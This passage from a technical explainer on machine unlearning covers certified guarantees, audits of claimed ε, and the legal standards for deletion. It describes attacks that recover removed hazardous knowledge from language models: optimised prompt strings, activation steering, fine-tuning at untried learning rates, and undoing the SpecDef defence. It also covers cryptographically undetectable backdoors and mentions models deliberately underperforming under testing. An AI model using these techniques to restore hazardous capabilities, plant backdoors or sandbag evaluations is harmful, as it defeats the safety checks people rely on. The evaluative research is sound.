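With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and γ = 0.01, the best choice is 200 steps. The noise added at each step then has a standard deviation of about 29, compared with 194 for output perturbation. But over 200 steps the combined standard deviation is 29 × √200, or about 407, which is more than twice that of output perturbation. The gradient steps can't repair this damage during the noisy phase, because each one moves the weight vector by at most 0.1.

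The pull towards zero changes the result because it shrinks old noise along with the old weights. The formula becomes

σ² = 72γλ ln(1/δ) × (C₀(1 − γλ)^T + C₁/λ)² / ε²,

provided that γλ is between a half and one. With λ = 50, so that γλ = 0.5, each dose has a standard deviation of about 4.1 after 30 steps, and the accumulated noise levels off at about 4.7. That is roughly one fortieth of the noise in output perturbation. But every step also halves the old weights. After 30 steps, a vector of length 20 has shrunk to about 0.00000002.

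A variant called model clipping limits the length of the whole weight vector at each step instead of limiting the gradient. It usually needs fewer steps but more noise in each.

### Where the speed-up comes from

Koloskova and colleagues tested both versions on a network with about 4,000 parameters for handwritten digits and one with about 20,000 for CIFAR-10. They deleted a random 10% of the training data and aimed for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The table gives the number of epochs (passes through the data) each method needed on CIFAR-10.

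| Accuracy reached | Retraining | Output perturbation | Noisy fine-tuning, gradient clipping | Noisy fine-tuning, model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 35% | 11 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 45% | 23 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

Noisy fine-tuning was faster than retraining at every accuracy level, but its advantage shrank at higher accuracies. Koloskova and colleagues attribute the speedup to useful information retained from the original model.

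The output perturbation column makes this explanation doubtful. That method adds noise with a norm 1,370 times that of the old weights, so it starts from a practically random model, yet it reached 40% accuracy in 12 epochs, compared with 18 for retraining. Old knowledge can hardly explain that difference, but the large random starting weights may have suited this network. Koloskova and colleagues also list different clipping and noise settings for different computing budgets, so the certified methods may have had more tuning than retraining did.

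The only fact the proof uses about the two starting models is that they are at most 2C₀ apart after clipping. That is true of any two models, including one whose weights are all zero. A certificate with ε = 1 therefore also implies that the result is nearly indistinguishable from what the same procedure would produce without the old model. Suppose a run from the old model fails to reach 40% accuracy within ten epochs 1% of the time. By the inequality, a run from all zeros fails at most 2.718 × 1% + 0.001%, or about 2.7%, of the time, so starting from the old model can barely help.

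This limit applies generally to methods that treat the original model as an arbitrary vector. They cannot separate what the model learned from the forget set and what it learned from the retained data, so at a small ε they have to erase both. The Newton step and rewinding can keep what was learned from the retained data because their proofs use the fact that the original and retrained models share that data.

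Some noise levels listed in the paper's appendix are also too low. In one setting, a single noisy step uses C₀ = 0.1, C₁ = 10, γ = 0.01 and λ = 1. The two runs start up to 0.2 apart, the pull towards zero reduces this to 0.198, and the gradients can add 0.2, for a gap of 0.398. The listed noise has a standard deviation of 0.281, so the gap is 1.41 standard deviations. A guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 allows a gap of only about 0.27 standard deviations. Other gradient-clipping entries give the same ratio. Unless the code used different values, the noise was about five times too small, and the proof supports an ε of about 6.6 for these runs.

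Koloskova and colleagues also tested a larger network, a ResNet-18 pretrained on public images. They kept its weights fixed and applied unlearning only to a small network of roughly 20,000 weights placed on top. On CIFAR-10, their method reached 85% accuracy in 9 epochs, about 10% sooner than retraining. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, it reached 60% in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. They can certify the whole model because the ResNet-18 was not trained on the private data.

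### How large a certified model can be

The table summarises what each method needs and the largest model to which these papers apply it.

| Method | Conditions | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step | A convex loss, the exact minimum, and noise during or after training | A linear layer on top of a large public network |
| Rewinding | Whole-dataset gradient descent, known limits on the gradient and its rate of change | ResNet-18, but outside the conditions of the proof |
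| Noisy fine-tuning, gradient clipping | Noisy steps on the retain set, with clipped gradients | About 20,000 weights, alone or on top of ResNet-18 |
| Noisy fine-tuning, model clipping | Noisy steps on the retain set, with clipped weights | Roughly a quarter of a million weights |

The last figure is an estimate based on the network's description in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. The virology developer's model is about 30,000 times as large. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the number of weights limits their method, because more weights mean more total noise.

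Training with differential privacy has scaled much further. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If somebody's private details appear in only one training sequence, Google can leave the model unchanged and still claim (ε, δ)-indistinguishability for that sequence. Google said such models were about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

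A differential privacy guarantee for single sequences doesn't help with hazardous virology, which is spread over many. The guarantee weakens to ε = 20 for ten sequences and is meaningless for thousands. Differential privacy is designed to let a model learn patterns shared by many documents, and a capability is usually such a pattern.

Some researchers prove weaker guarantees that are easier to meet. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* describes a method that builds two simple statistical models, one of all the data and one of the retain set, and uses the difference between their predictions to correct the original classifier's output. If the second model describes the retained data better than the first, the corrected classifier is provably no further from the ideal predictions than the original, on average over all inputs. The paper includes a test for part of this condition.

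An average divergence of 0.001 over 10,000 patients is compatible with a divergence of 10 for one patient and none for the rest, and that one could be the patient who withdrew. The paper states explicitly that the guarantee doesn't apply to individual examples. The correction can also be applied on top of the old classifier, which leaves the weights unchanged, so the method is suppression. A developer can train the correction into the weights, but that doesn't guarantee anything about what the weights contain.

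### Testing a claimed ε

A proof can contain a mistake, and a developer can apply a valid one to a model that doesn't meet its conditions. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, which Anastasia Koloskova co-wrote, therefore tests claims about ε by experiment, as follows:

1. The auditors set aside some candidate data, divided into single examples or larger groups.
2. They pick half of the candidates at random, train a model on the retain set plus that half, and then unlearn it. The model never sees the other half.
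3. They examine the unlearned model's confidence on all the candidates and guess which ones they had picked. They may skip some.
4. They repeat the experiment and count the correct guesses.

Beforehand, they run the whole process many times to learn what confidence scores to expect for unlearned data and for data the model never saw.

If unlearning works perfectly, the guesses are no better than chance. A larger ε permits better guesses, so a good score proves that ε is at least a certain size. With six groups, for example, there are 20 ways to pick three, and a blind guess at the whole selection is right 5% of the time. Two models that have unlearned different selections are each within ε of the same retrained reference, so they are within 2ε of each other. With δ = 0, the probability of guessing the whole selection correctly is then at most

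e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19).

At ε = 1, this is 28%. If the auditors were right much more often than that over many runs, they could reject the claim that ε = 1.

### A certificate used outside its conditions

The highest reading, 142.5, came from a method that takes a Newton-style step and adds a little noise. According to the auditors, the method's proof assumes a convex loss, but they applied the method to a neural network trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives the results for random forget sets, including each model's accuracy on the images it had unlearned and on new images.

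| Method | Lower bound on ε | Accuracy on unlearned images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton-style step, noise 0.001 | 142.5 | 67% | 51% |
| Newton-style step, noise 0.005 | 28.5 | 51% | 42% |
| Newton-style step, noise 0.01 | 0.2 | 21% | 19% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 59% | 53% |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 59% | 54% |

A simple accuracy comparison was enough to audit this model. A model that had never seen the unlearned images would have been about as accurate on them as on new ones, but this one was 16 points more accurate on the unlearned images. Adding more noise reduced the gap to 0.2 points, but the model lost most of its accuracy.

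A reading of 142.5 corresponds to about 71% correct guesses on the 3,000 images the auditors chose to guess in each run, a figure obtained by working backwards through their formula. It does not mean that every deleted image was completely exposed, and for a single image, 71% accuracy would be weak evidence. The reading is so high because the definition covers the whole forget set at once, and guessing 71% of 3,000 images correctly by luck is almost impossible.

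The auditors' calculation assumes δ = 0. Certificates usually allow a small δ, but this method still does badly when one is included. A model retrained on the retain set alone contains no information about which images the auditors picked, so guesses based on it would do this well with a probability of about e^(−285). By the definition, guesses based on an unlearned model would do this well with a probability of at most e^ε × e^(−285) + δ. For δ = 0.00001, the auditors' result is compatible only with an ε in the hundreds.

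### A clean result at ε = 100,000

The auditors also tested model clipping, the version of noisy fine-tuning that limits the length of the weight vector. Their lower bound was about 0 at every setting they tried, with nominal ε ranging from 1 to 100,000. An ε of 100,000 provides no meaningful guarantee, so the near-zero lower bound can't have confirmed one.

One reason is that this audit could never have produced a high reading. For the certified methods, the auditors used only six groups of 750 images each, because the noise made smaller groups too hard to detect. Even if they had guessed every selection correctly in all 100 runs, their formula would have given a lower bound on ε of only about 3.2. The paper gives a maximum of 4.00 for ten runs, but doesn't divide by two to account for the 2ε above. The audit therefore could not have refuted a claim of ε = 5, however badly the method worked.

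Another reason is that the method probably leaks far less than its nominal ε allows. In the setting with ε = 100,000, each of about 4,000 noisy steps shrinks the weight vector to length 0.225 and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each weight. Across a quarter of a million weights, that noise has a length of about 0.5, more than twice that of the weight vector. After a dozen steps, hardly anything of the old model is left. The proven bound doesn't reflect this because it has to cover the worst case.

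The reading was also about 0 after the first noisy step, long before the proof's guarantee applies. The auditors looked only at the model's confidence in its answers, and a heavily shrunken, noisy network answers everything poorly. An attacker who examined the weights directly might have found more at that point.

Rewinding also passed the audit with low readings. To satisfy its proof, the auditors had to use the whole dataset for every training step and keep training short, because the noise grows quickly with the number of steps. The resulting model classified only about 4% of CIFAR-100 images correctly even before unlearning, so it had learned little that anyone could detect afterwards.

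Methods without a certificate sometimes pass the audit too. The auditors trained a model with 825,220 parameters to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, then had it unlearn the lines of some roles. Gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning had a reading of only 0.17 here, compared with 79.5 on CIFAR-100.

The audited lower bound on ε is closer to the nominal guarantee when the model is tiny and the auditors can see its weights. For a convex problem with a single weight, the audit gave a lower bound of 0.39 when the nominal ε was 1, and 2.5 when it was 10. Even there, the true ε could be anywhere between the lower bound and the nominal value.

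The proof's conditions and the amount of noise are therefore worth checking before running any attack on a certified method. A short calculation shows that the noise listed by Koloskova and colleagues supports an ε of about 6.6 instead of 1. An audit with six groups and 100 runs might have cast doubt on ε = 1, but even with perfect guesses it could not have shown a value as high as 6.6.

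## What a successful or a failed attack proves

A good audit result proves nothing if the audit could not have produced a bad one. Elicitation tests can also mislead. A successful attack may have given the model the knowledge it seemed to uncover. A failed attack may mean that the testers missed a better one, or that unlearning damaged the model so badly that it can no longer answer anything.

### Recovery or fresh teaching

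Suppose the virology developer's model scores 26% on hazardous biology questions after unlearning. A tester then fine-tunes it on fifty papers, and the score rises to 60%. Fine-tuning on virology can itself teach virology, so the tester needs to give the same fine-tuning to a control model that never had the knowledge. If the control reaches 58%, the gain came from the papers, but if it reaches only 30%, most of the gain came from what was already in the weights. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, so two scores near 50% must differ by about four points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

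Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that attacks on unlearned models often add information. They tested Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU's made-up authors were invented, so it could not have known about them. After they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. This works as a control only if no author appears in both the training and the held-out questions, and Feng and colleagues say the questions were about different people. The invented biographies seem to share patterns that help a model guess, so a relearning result on TOFU overstates what was left in the weights unless the tester subtracts this effect.

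According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless data should ideally not restore the target knowledge in a retrained model, but it tends to do so in an unlearned one. *FIT to Forget* (2026) shows how to build the pair of models needed for this comparison from synthetic data. Its researchers checked that the base model did badly on the new material, then fine-tuned one copy on all of it and another, the control, on the retain set alone. This method takes little compute, but it works only for knowledge that researchers add in a late round of fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. For hazardous virology, the nearest thing to a control is a model trained from scratch on filtered text.

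An attack prompt can also contain the answers. Łucki and colleagues searched for a single 100-token string that, placed before WMDP biology questions, would make an unlearned model answer them. The string raised accuracy to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a string of that length can hold about 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues, who re-examined the attack, estimate that 55% of the answers would take about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle have contained them.

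Their estimate is probably too high. Guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right, and raising that to 55% takes only about 0.29 bits per question, or roughly 380 bits in all. But having the capacity to store the answers doesn't show that they are stored. The search used fewer than ten questions, so the answers to the other thousand or more must have come from another source, possibly the original model, whose activations guided the search.

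Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model until it had memorised the WMDP biology answers. They used seven questions to optimise a string on that model, then gave the string to an unaltered copy, whose score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge. That may have happened here, but the unaltered copy already contained some biology knowledge, and the string may only have helped to elicit it. Testing a string optimised on a copy that hadn't memorised the answers would have helped to separate the two explanations.

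Other recoveries are much harder to explain as teaching. Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned a model unlearned with RMU on five samples from the retain set. Its biology score rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Fine-tuning on five samples of permitted text is very unlikely to have taught the model the answers to about 400 more questions.

The scoring method can also change the verdict. With the 100-token string, accuracy was 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took the letter, A to D, to which the model gave the highest probability, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. A real attacker wants a written answer, so the first figure alone would exaggerate the danger. Scoring by letter can also hide a leak. In a test that searched for short prompts leading to the right answer, one unlearned model wrote out correct answers more often than the original did,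 although it was worse at picking letters. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting leaks in several answer formats.

### Broken models resist attacks

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, show how a low recovery score can mislead. TRIAGE measures how much unlearning changes a model on three kinds of text: the target, permitted text on the same subject, and general text. For each weight, it averages the squared slope of the loss over a set of passages. It then compares the full list of averages before and after unlearning:

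change = (distance between the old and new lists) / (length of the old list).

Ataee and Triantafillou also attacked each unlearned model by fine-tuning it on 50 documents from the forget set, five times over. The table gives results for four methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Before unlearning, this model scored 69.8% on hazardous biology and 65.7% on general knowledge.

| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after the attack | General knowledge after unlearning | Change on general text |
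|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 69.8% | 70.5% | 65.7% | 0.2% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 0.2% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 1.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 15.3% |

ATU and gradient ascent had the least knowledge recovered, but this doesn't show that they are robust. ATU had removed nothing, so there was nothing to recover. Gradient ascent had damaged the model so badly that it was close to guessing on every subject. The model's large change on general text and low general-knowledge score are warning signs of this kind of collapse.

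A tester can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much hazardous knowledge an attack recovered. Gradient ascent had ruined another model, Zephyr-7B, in the same way, but the attack partly repaired it. General accuracy rose from 0.263 to 0.545, and average accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions rose by 16.5 percentage points. A tester who looked only at the hazardous questions would have attributed the whole increase to recovered hazardous knowledge. But the attack restored about 83% of the lost general accuracy and only about 55% of the lost hazardous accuracy, so much of the increase may have come from the model being able to answer questions again.

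That distinction matters for judging the unlearning method, though an attacker gets the hazardous answers either way. Testers can tell the two cases apart by measuring unrelated knowledge before and after every attack.

Ataee and Triantafillou tried only one attack strength, with a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and they expect a stronger attack to recover more. They also had no control model that lacked the knowledge. The 50 documents added less than a point to the ATU model's score, but that model already had the knowledge, so this result doesn't show how much they would raise the score of a model without it.

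### Zero successes in 3,000 attempts

When no attack works, testers can still estimate an upper limit on the success rate. Suppose they make 3,000 attempts, and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. If all 3,000 fail, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit.

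A success rate of 0.1% would still allow about 1,000 successes in a million queries, and a popular chatbot can receive that many queries quickly. To keep the chance of even one success in a million queries below 5%, the success rate has to be below about one in 20 million. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 58 million attempts without a success.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts at the same question may not be, because some questions may leak often and others never. If the testers draw 30 questions at random, put each to the model 100 times and see no leaks, they have shown only that at most about 9.5% of such questions leak readily.

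Even a perfectly calculated bound covers only attempts drawn in the same way as those in the test. A bound from questions in plain English doesn't apply to Farsi, the language in which Doshi and Stickland got their largest increase. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from each failure. Suppose a model reveals a protocol only after a particular sequence of ten words, each from a list of 1,000. A random sequence has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of working, so random testing almost certainly won't find it. But if each correct word makes the protocol slightly more likely, and the attacker can see that probability, they can find the words one at a time, in at most 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 attempts.

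Real models rarely give such clean feedback, but automated prompt searches use the same principle. The 0.1% bound therefore does not limit an optimising attacker at all, because it describes an average over the testers' prompts and the attacker is looking for the exception.

### Sixteen tries at the same question

A test of the unlearning method LUNAR shows how much repeated sampling can reveal. LUNAR edits one weight matrix so that forbidden questions produce activations like those that lead to "I don't know". The tester used LUNAR to remove facts about made-up contracts from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The unlearned model answered correctly about 5% of the time on a single try, but it answered about 30% of the questions correctly at least once in sixteen tries.

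If every question had the same 5% chance on every try, the sixteen-try figure would be

1 − 0.95^16 = 56%.

Any variation between questions lowers this figure, so the observed 30% means successes were concentrated on some questions. For example, the numbers would fit fairly well if a third of the questions leaked on 15% of tries and the rest never leaked. The single-try rate would then be 5% and the sixteen-try rate about 31%. An attacker with sixteen tries at a leaky question would succeed 93% of the time.

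A developer who reported only the 5% would therefore understate the risk for some facts and overstate it for others. In hazardous virology, the risk depends heavily on which steps of a protocol are among the third of facts that leak.

The tester then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that overlapped enough with the correct ones. After five passes, the single-try success rate rose from 5% to 60%. This attack requires someone who can already recognise the right answer. Each reward also gives the model a little information about that answer, so a control would be useful too.

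Another attack on the same model is harder to explain as teaching. The tester compared the model's activations on questions it refused with those on questions it answered, which revealed the layer that LUNAR had edited. Shifting the activations at that layer raised the single-try rate to 45%. This attack did not use the original weights, and it used the correct answers only to score the results and choose the strength of the shift. Much of the supposedly removed information must therefore still have been in the model's weights. The contracts were synthetic, though, and real knowledge that is spread more widely through a model may be harder to recover.

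### Learning rates nobody had tried

The results of fine-tuning attacks also depend on their settings, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier defences by fine-tuning the models at several learning rates. The table gives the average number of steps each model needed to reach 60% on WMDP biology, or its final score if it did not get there within 510 steps.

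| Model | Score before the attack | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, 8 billion parameters | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 26% | Fell short, at 56% | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | Fell short, at 47% | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29% | Fell short, at 31% | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Trained on strongly filtered data | 41% | No result | No result | Fell short, at 48% | 126 |

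TAR appears to withstand the attack at the lowest rate, with a gain of only two points in 510 steps, but it fails after about 126 steps at five times that rate. At the highest rate, all nine unlearning methods tested reached 60% within an average of 66 steps. A developer who tried only the lowest rate could have published an accurate but very misleading result.

The filtered model, which O'Brien and colleagues trained, is a rough control. It still reached 62% in about 126 steps at the highest learning rate, so this attack can teach a model a good deal, or at least teach it to do well on the questions. The original Llama model also rose from only 48% to above 60% after the same training. Speed is better evidence of leftover knowledge, since the unlearned models reached 60% two to six times faster than the filtered one. That comparison is imperfect too, because the filtered model is a different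 model that barely learns at low learning rates. It also failed much sooner here than in O'Brien and colleagues' own tests, so the choice of training text, settings and questions must matter a lot.

Rosati and colleagues then built their own defence, SpecDef, which resisted fine-tuning at every learning rate they tried. SpecDef stretches some of a model's weight matrices by a large factor and adds layers that cancel the effect. The model answers exactly as before, but its loss becomes so steep in some directions that ordinary fine-tuning steps overshoot and ruin the model. With a large enough factor, SpecDef also withstood three optimisers designed to cope with steep losses.

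By the usual standards this would be an excellent test result, yet SpecDef removes no knowledge at all, and Rosati and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can undo it. The attacker replaces one stretched layer with k layers that do the same job, which reduces a stretch of M to

M^(1/k)

per layer. A stretch of 100,000 spread over two layers is about 316 each. In their experiment on one layer, fine-tuning worked again once the stretch per layer was down to about 316, but still failed at 1,000. Even a stretch of a billion needed only three extra layers. The theorem covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing down training, under standard assumptions about the network.

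### Behaviour that no efficient test can find

A better search would have exposed TAR's weakness, but some hidden behaviours are beyond any practical search. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change an application very slightly and get it approved. Random checks won't reveal the backdoor, because the altered applications almost never occur by chance.

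Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant such a backdoor in any classifier. Somebody who can only query the altered model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. For certain simple kinds of model, the backdoor remains undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights and the training data. These limits apply to every efficient test, including those not yet invented. They also show that some backdoors survive further training by the customer.

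The theorem is about deliberately planted capabilities, and is no reason to think that ordinary unlearning hides virology this way. An attacker who downloads the model but lacks the key faces the same obstacle as the tester, at least where the proof covers people with access to the weights. The danger comes from the key holder and anyone who gets the key from them. For an auditor, the theorem is mainly a reason not to rely on tests alone when the developer may be dishonest.

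The alternative is to verify the training, for example with the logs or cryptographic proofs described earlier. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this check must cover the random numbers as well as the data and the algorithm, because some of their backdoors can be planted by tampering with the random numbers alone. An auditor could supply the numbers, or several parties could generate them together.

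In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) identifies a case where the defender is better off. If an attacker installs a hidden rule only by choosing the labels on some training examples, the attacker's training procedure must be able to learn that rule from labelled examples. A defender with an equally large set of labelled triggers and non-triggers can then run the same procedure to obtain a working copy of the rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor installed this way that worked for the attacker but could not be reconstructed.

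That helps only someone who already has examples of the trigger, and an auditor with no reason to be suspicious would have none. Kaneko also excludes attackers who rig the random numbers or write a rule directly into the weights, though a developer could do either.

### Stronger tests and stated budgets

People who favour elicitation tests can accept these limits and still defend the method. Developers can test a model against more than they expect a real attacker to do, as Che and colleagues recommend. They can also state the budget. Nobody can check the bare claim that a capability is gone, but another team could check a claim like this one:

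"We fine-tuned the model on 1,000 virology papers for up to 10,000 steps at each of six learning rates. Its score never rose more than three points above that of a control given the same training."

If the other team recovers the capability within that budget, the claim is false. If it needs ten times as much, the claim stands, and the regulator has learned roughly how large a budget an attack needs.

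Feng and colleagues propose a budget that limits how much information the tester may add. This suits a claim that information is gone from the weights, because information the tester adds could be mistaken for information the weights kept. It suits a safety claim less well, because a real attacker will use every paper they can find. The virology developer should therefore report the score after the strongest attack as well as the difference from the control. If the control also becomes dangerous after the same training, better unlearning won't solve the problem.

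Budgets also help measure how much a defence adds to the resources an attacker needs. Rosati and colleagues distinguish between preventing accidental misuse and stopping a determined attacker, and consider SpecDef useful only for the former. When they applied it to every layer of a 360-million-parameter model, undoing it required about four to ten times as many parameters, depending on the stretch. At the top of that range, the attack used 9.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.63, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That might discourage a casual user, but one ordinary graphics card can still run the attack.

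The budget has to cover the search for good settings as well as the final attack. For TAR, the claim "withstood 510 steps" would have been true but nearly useless. Testers also have to report, as part of the budget, which kinds of attack they tried. Splitting a layer in two takes little extra computing, but a team that hadn't thought of it could have used its whole budget on ordinary fine-tuning and concluded that SpecDef was secure.

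## What a legal or regulatory attestation can truthfully say

A developer can report an attacker's budget precisely without addressing what the law requires. Privacy laws, consumer-protection orders and AI safety rules have different requirements, and none of the texts discussed here defines what it means to remove data or a capability from a trained model. Before signing an attestation, a developer therefore has to work out which technical standard is closest to the legal requirement.

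### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data on any of several grounds, such as having withdrawn the consent the organisation relied on. Exceptions include legal duties to keep records and some research. The organisation normally has a month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex.

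Article 17 doesn't mention models. Machine-learning researchers often assume that it covers models anyway, but Bogen and colleagues note that this is still very much in dispute. They think it would be extreme to read the article as requiring a whole model to be erased at one person's request, because the model also learned from the data of thousands of other people.

If the duty does extend to the model, the closest technical standard is the retrained reference, since the patient is asking the hospital to stop using her data. But Article 17 doesn't specify how close to the reference a model has to be, so no value of ε guarantees compliance. The hospital can avoid this problem by retraining overnight. The law may still require it to keep the notes in her medical file, so its attestation should address the file and the classifier separately.

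The deadline is harder to meet for a large language model that takes weeks to train. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a developer could collect requests and retrain once per batch, but it would still have to retrain repeatedly.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. At Ireland's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, considered whether a developer could therefore argue that its model contains no personal data. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in the weights. Some models can never qualify as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.

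For other models, the EDPB sets two conditions. The likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model must be insignificant for every person in the training data, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. The relevant factors include:

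- the training data, the model and the training procedure
- who can get access to the model
- what other information an attacker might have
- how much time and money it would take to get that information
- current technology and how it is developing.

This test assumes a weaker attacker than (ε, δ)-indistinguishability does, because cost and time matter. It can also cover information that many unlearning proofs leave out, such as answers an insurer saved before the patient withdrew.

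The EDPB accepts that a model available only to employees may need less testing than a public one. In both cases, regulators should consider direct access to the model as well as queries. The EDPB also notes that measures on a model's outputs may reduce leaks through queries without affecting what someone with direct access can extract. An output filter is therefore poor support for a claim that an open-weight model is anonymous.

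According to the EDPB, passing tests against well-known, state-of-the-art attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. The EDPB says regulators should also look at the model's design, including any use of differential privacy, and at records of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly. If a regulator can't confirm from these that the developer took effective measures, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

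Unlearning one patient's data doesn't make a classifier anonymous, because the model may still leak data about everyone else it was trained on. The closest formal guarantee to anonymity is differential privacy with a small ε, because it covers everyone in the training data. But the EDPB doesn't give a maximum ε or a numerical threshold for "insignificant".

Developers have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous. According to the EDPB, if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then anonymizes it, and can show that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation and the earlier violation shouldn't affect its later use. Regulators should be especially careful with such claims when the developer makes them only after someone has found a violation.

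The definition of personal data may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition, under which information could be personal data for one organisation but not for another that has no reasonable way of identifying the person. An attestation of anonymity should therefore include the version of the law it is based on.

### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes ordered companies to delete models outright. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete every model or algorithm developed wholly or partly with biometric data from users of its Ever app, and to confirm the deletion in writing. The FTC imposed similar terms in 2022 on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from children who used a weight-loss app, and in 2023 on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition.

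These orders concern how a company made a model, so they most resemble certification of the procedure. On a plain reading, unlearning would not have satisfied the Everalbum order, because the company would still have developed the unlearned model partly with the users' data, even if its ε were tiny. A new model trained from scratch on other data would have complied. It is less clear whether the company could have kept a new model trained to imitate the old one.

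The orders bind only the companies named in them, but the Everalbum case shows a risk for anyone who signs an attestation. The FTC accused the company of keeping photos after telling users it would delete them when they deactivated their accounts. US law prohibits deceptive business practices, so a false claim about deletion can itself be a violation.

Unlike the GDPR, the California Consumer Privacy Act mentions AI explicitly. Under AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the act, personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. Californians can ask a business to delete personal information that it collected from them, so the amendment strengthens the case for applying this right to models. The amendment doesn't include a method for deleting information from a model's weights.

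The phrase "capable of outputting" suggests an elicitation test. A business could still argue that suppression is enough, because a system with a reliable output filter is no longer capable of revealing the information. That argument would be weak if the model's weights were open. The Act also exempts much of the medical information that other privacy laws cover, so a patient in California might not be able to use the Act against a hospital.

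### Dangerous capabilities under the EU code

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary code, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 signatories in September 2026, plus xAI for the safety chapter alone, and mentioned no revision. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which all publish model weights, were not on the list. Developers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls.

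The safety chapter probably doesn't apply to the virology developer. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the law presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token of training text. For 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³,

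or about a fourteenth of the threshold. The Commission can designate smaller models too, but size alone would not bring this one under the chapter, whatever it knows about viruses.

The chapter is still a useful guide to what a regulator might ask for. It requires safety measures to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking (using prompts to get round a model's safeguards), given how the developer plans to release the model. Its examples include filtering the training data and training the model to refuse, but not unlearning. A developer that relies on unlearning would therefore have to justify it with test results.

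The chapter's requirements for those tests are close to the case for elicitation made earlier:

- Testers use state-of-the-art methods and try to avoid underestimating the model, including when it deliberately underperforms.
- They at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and the tools it will have in use.
- They get suitable access, which may include activations and a version with the fewest safety measures. For most risks, 20 working days is an appropriate length of time.
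- Independent experts also test the model, unless an exemption applies or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified.

The developer then has to describe how testers elicited the model's capabilities, provide all relevant results, and compare the model's risks when safety measures are in place to its risks when it is fully elicited. For an unlearned model, that comparison matters more than the score on ordinary questions. The chapter sets no general pass mark, so each developer has to define and justify its own criteria, including a safety margin.

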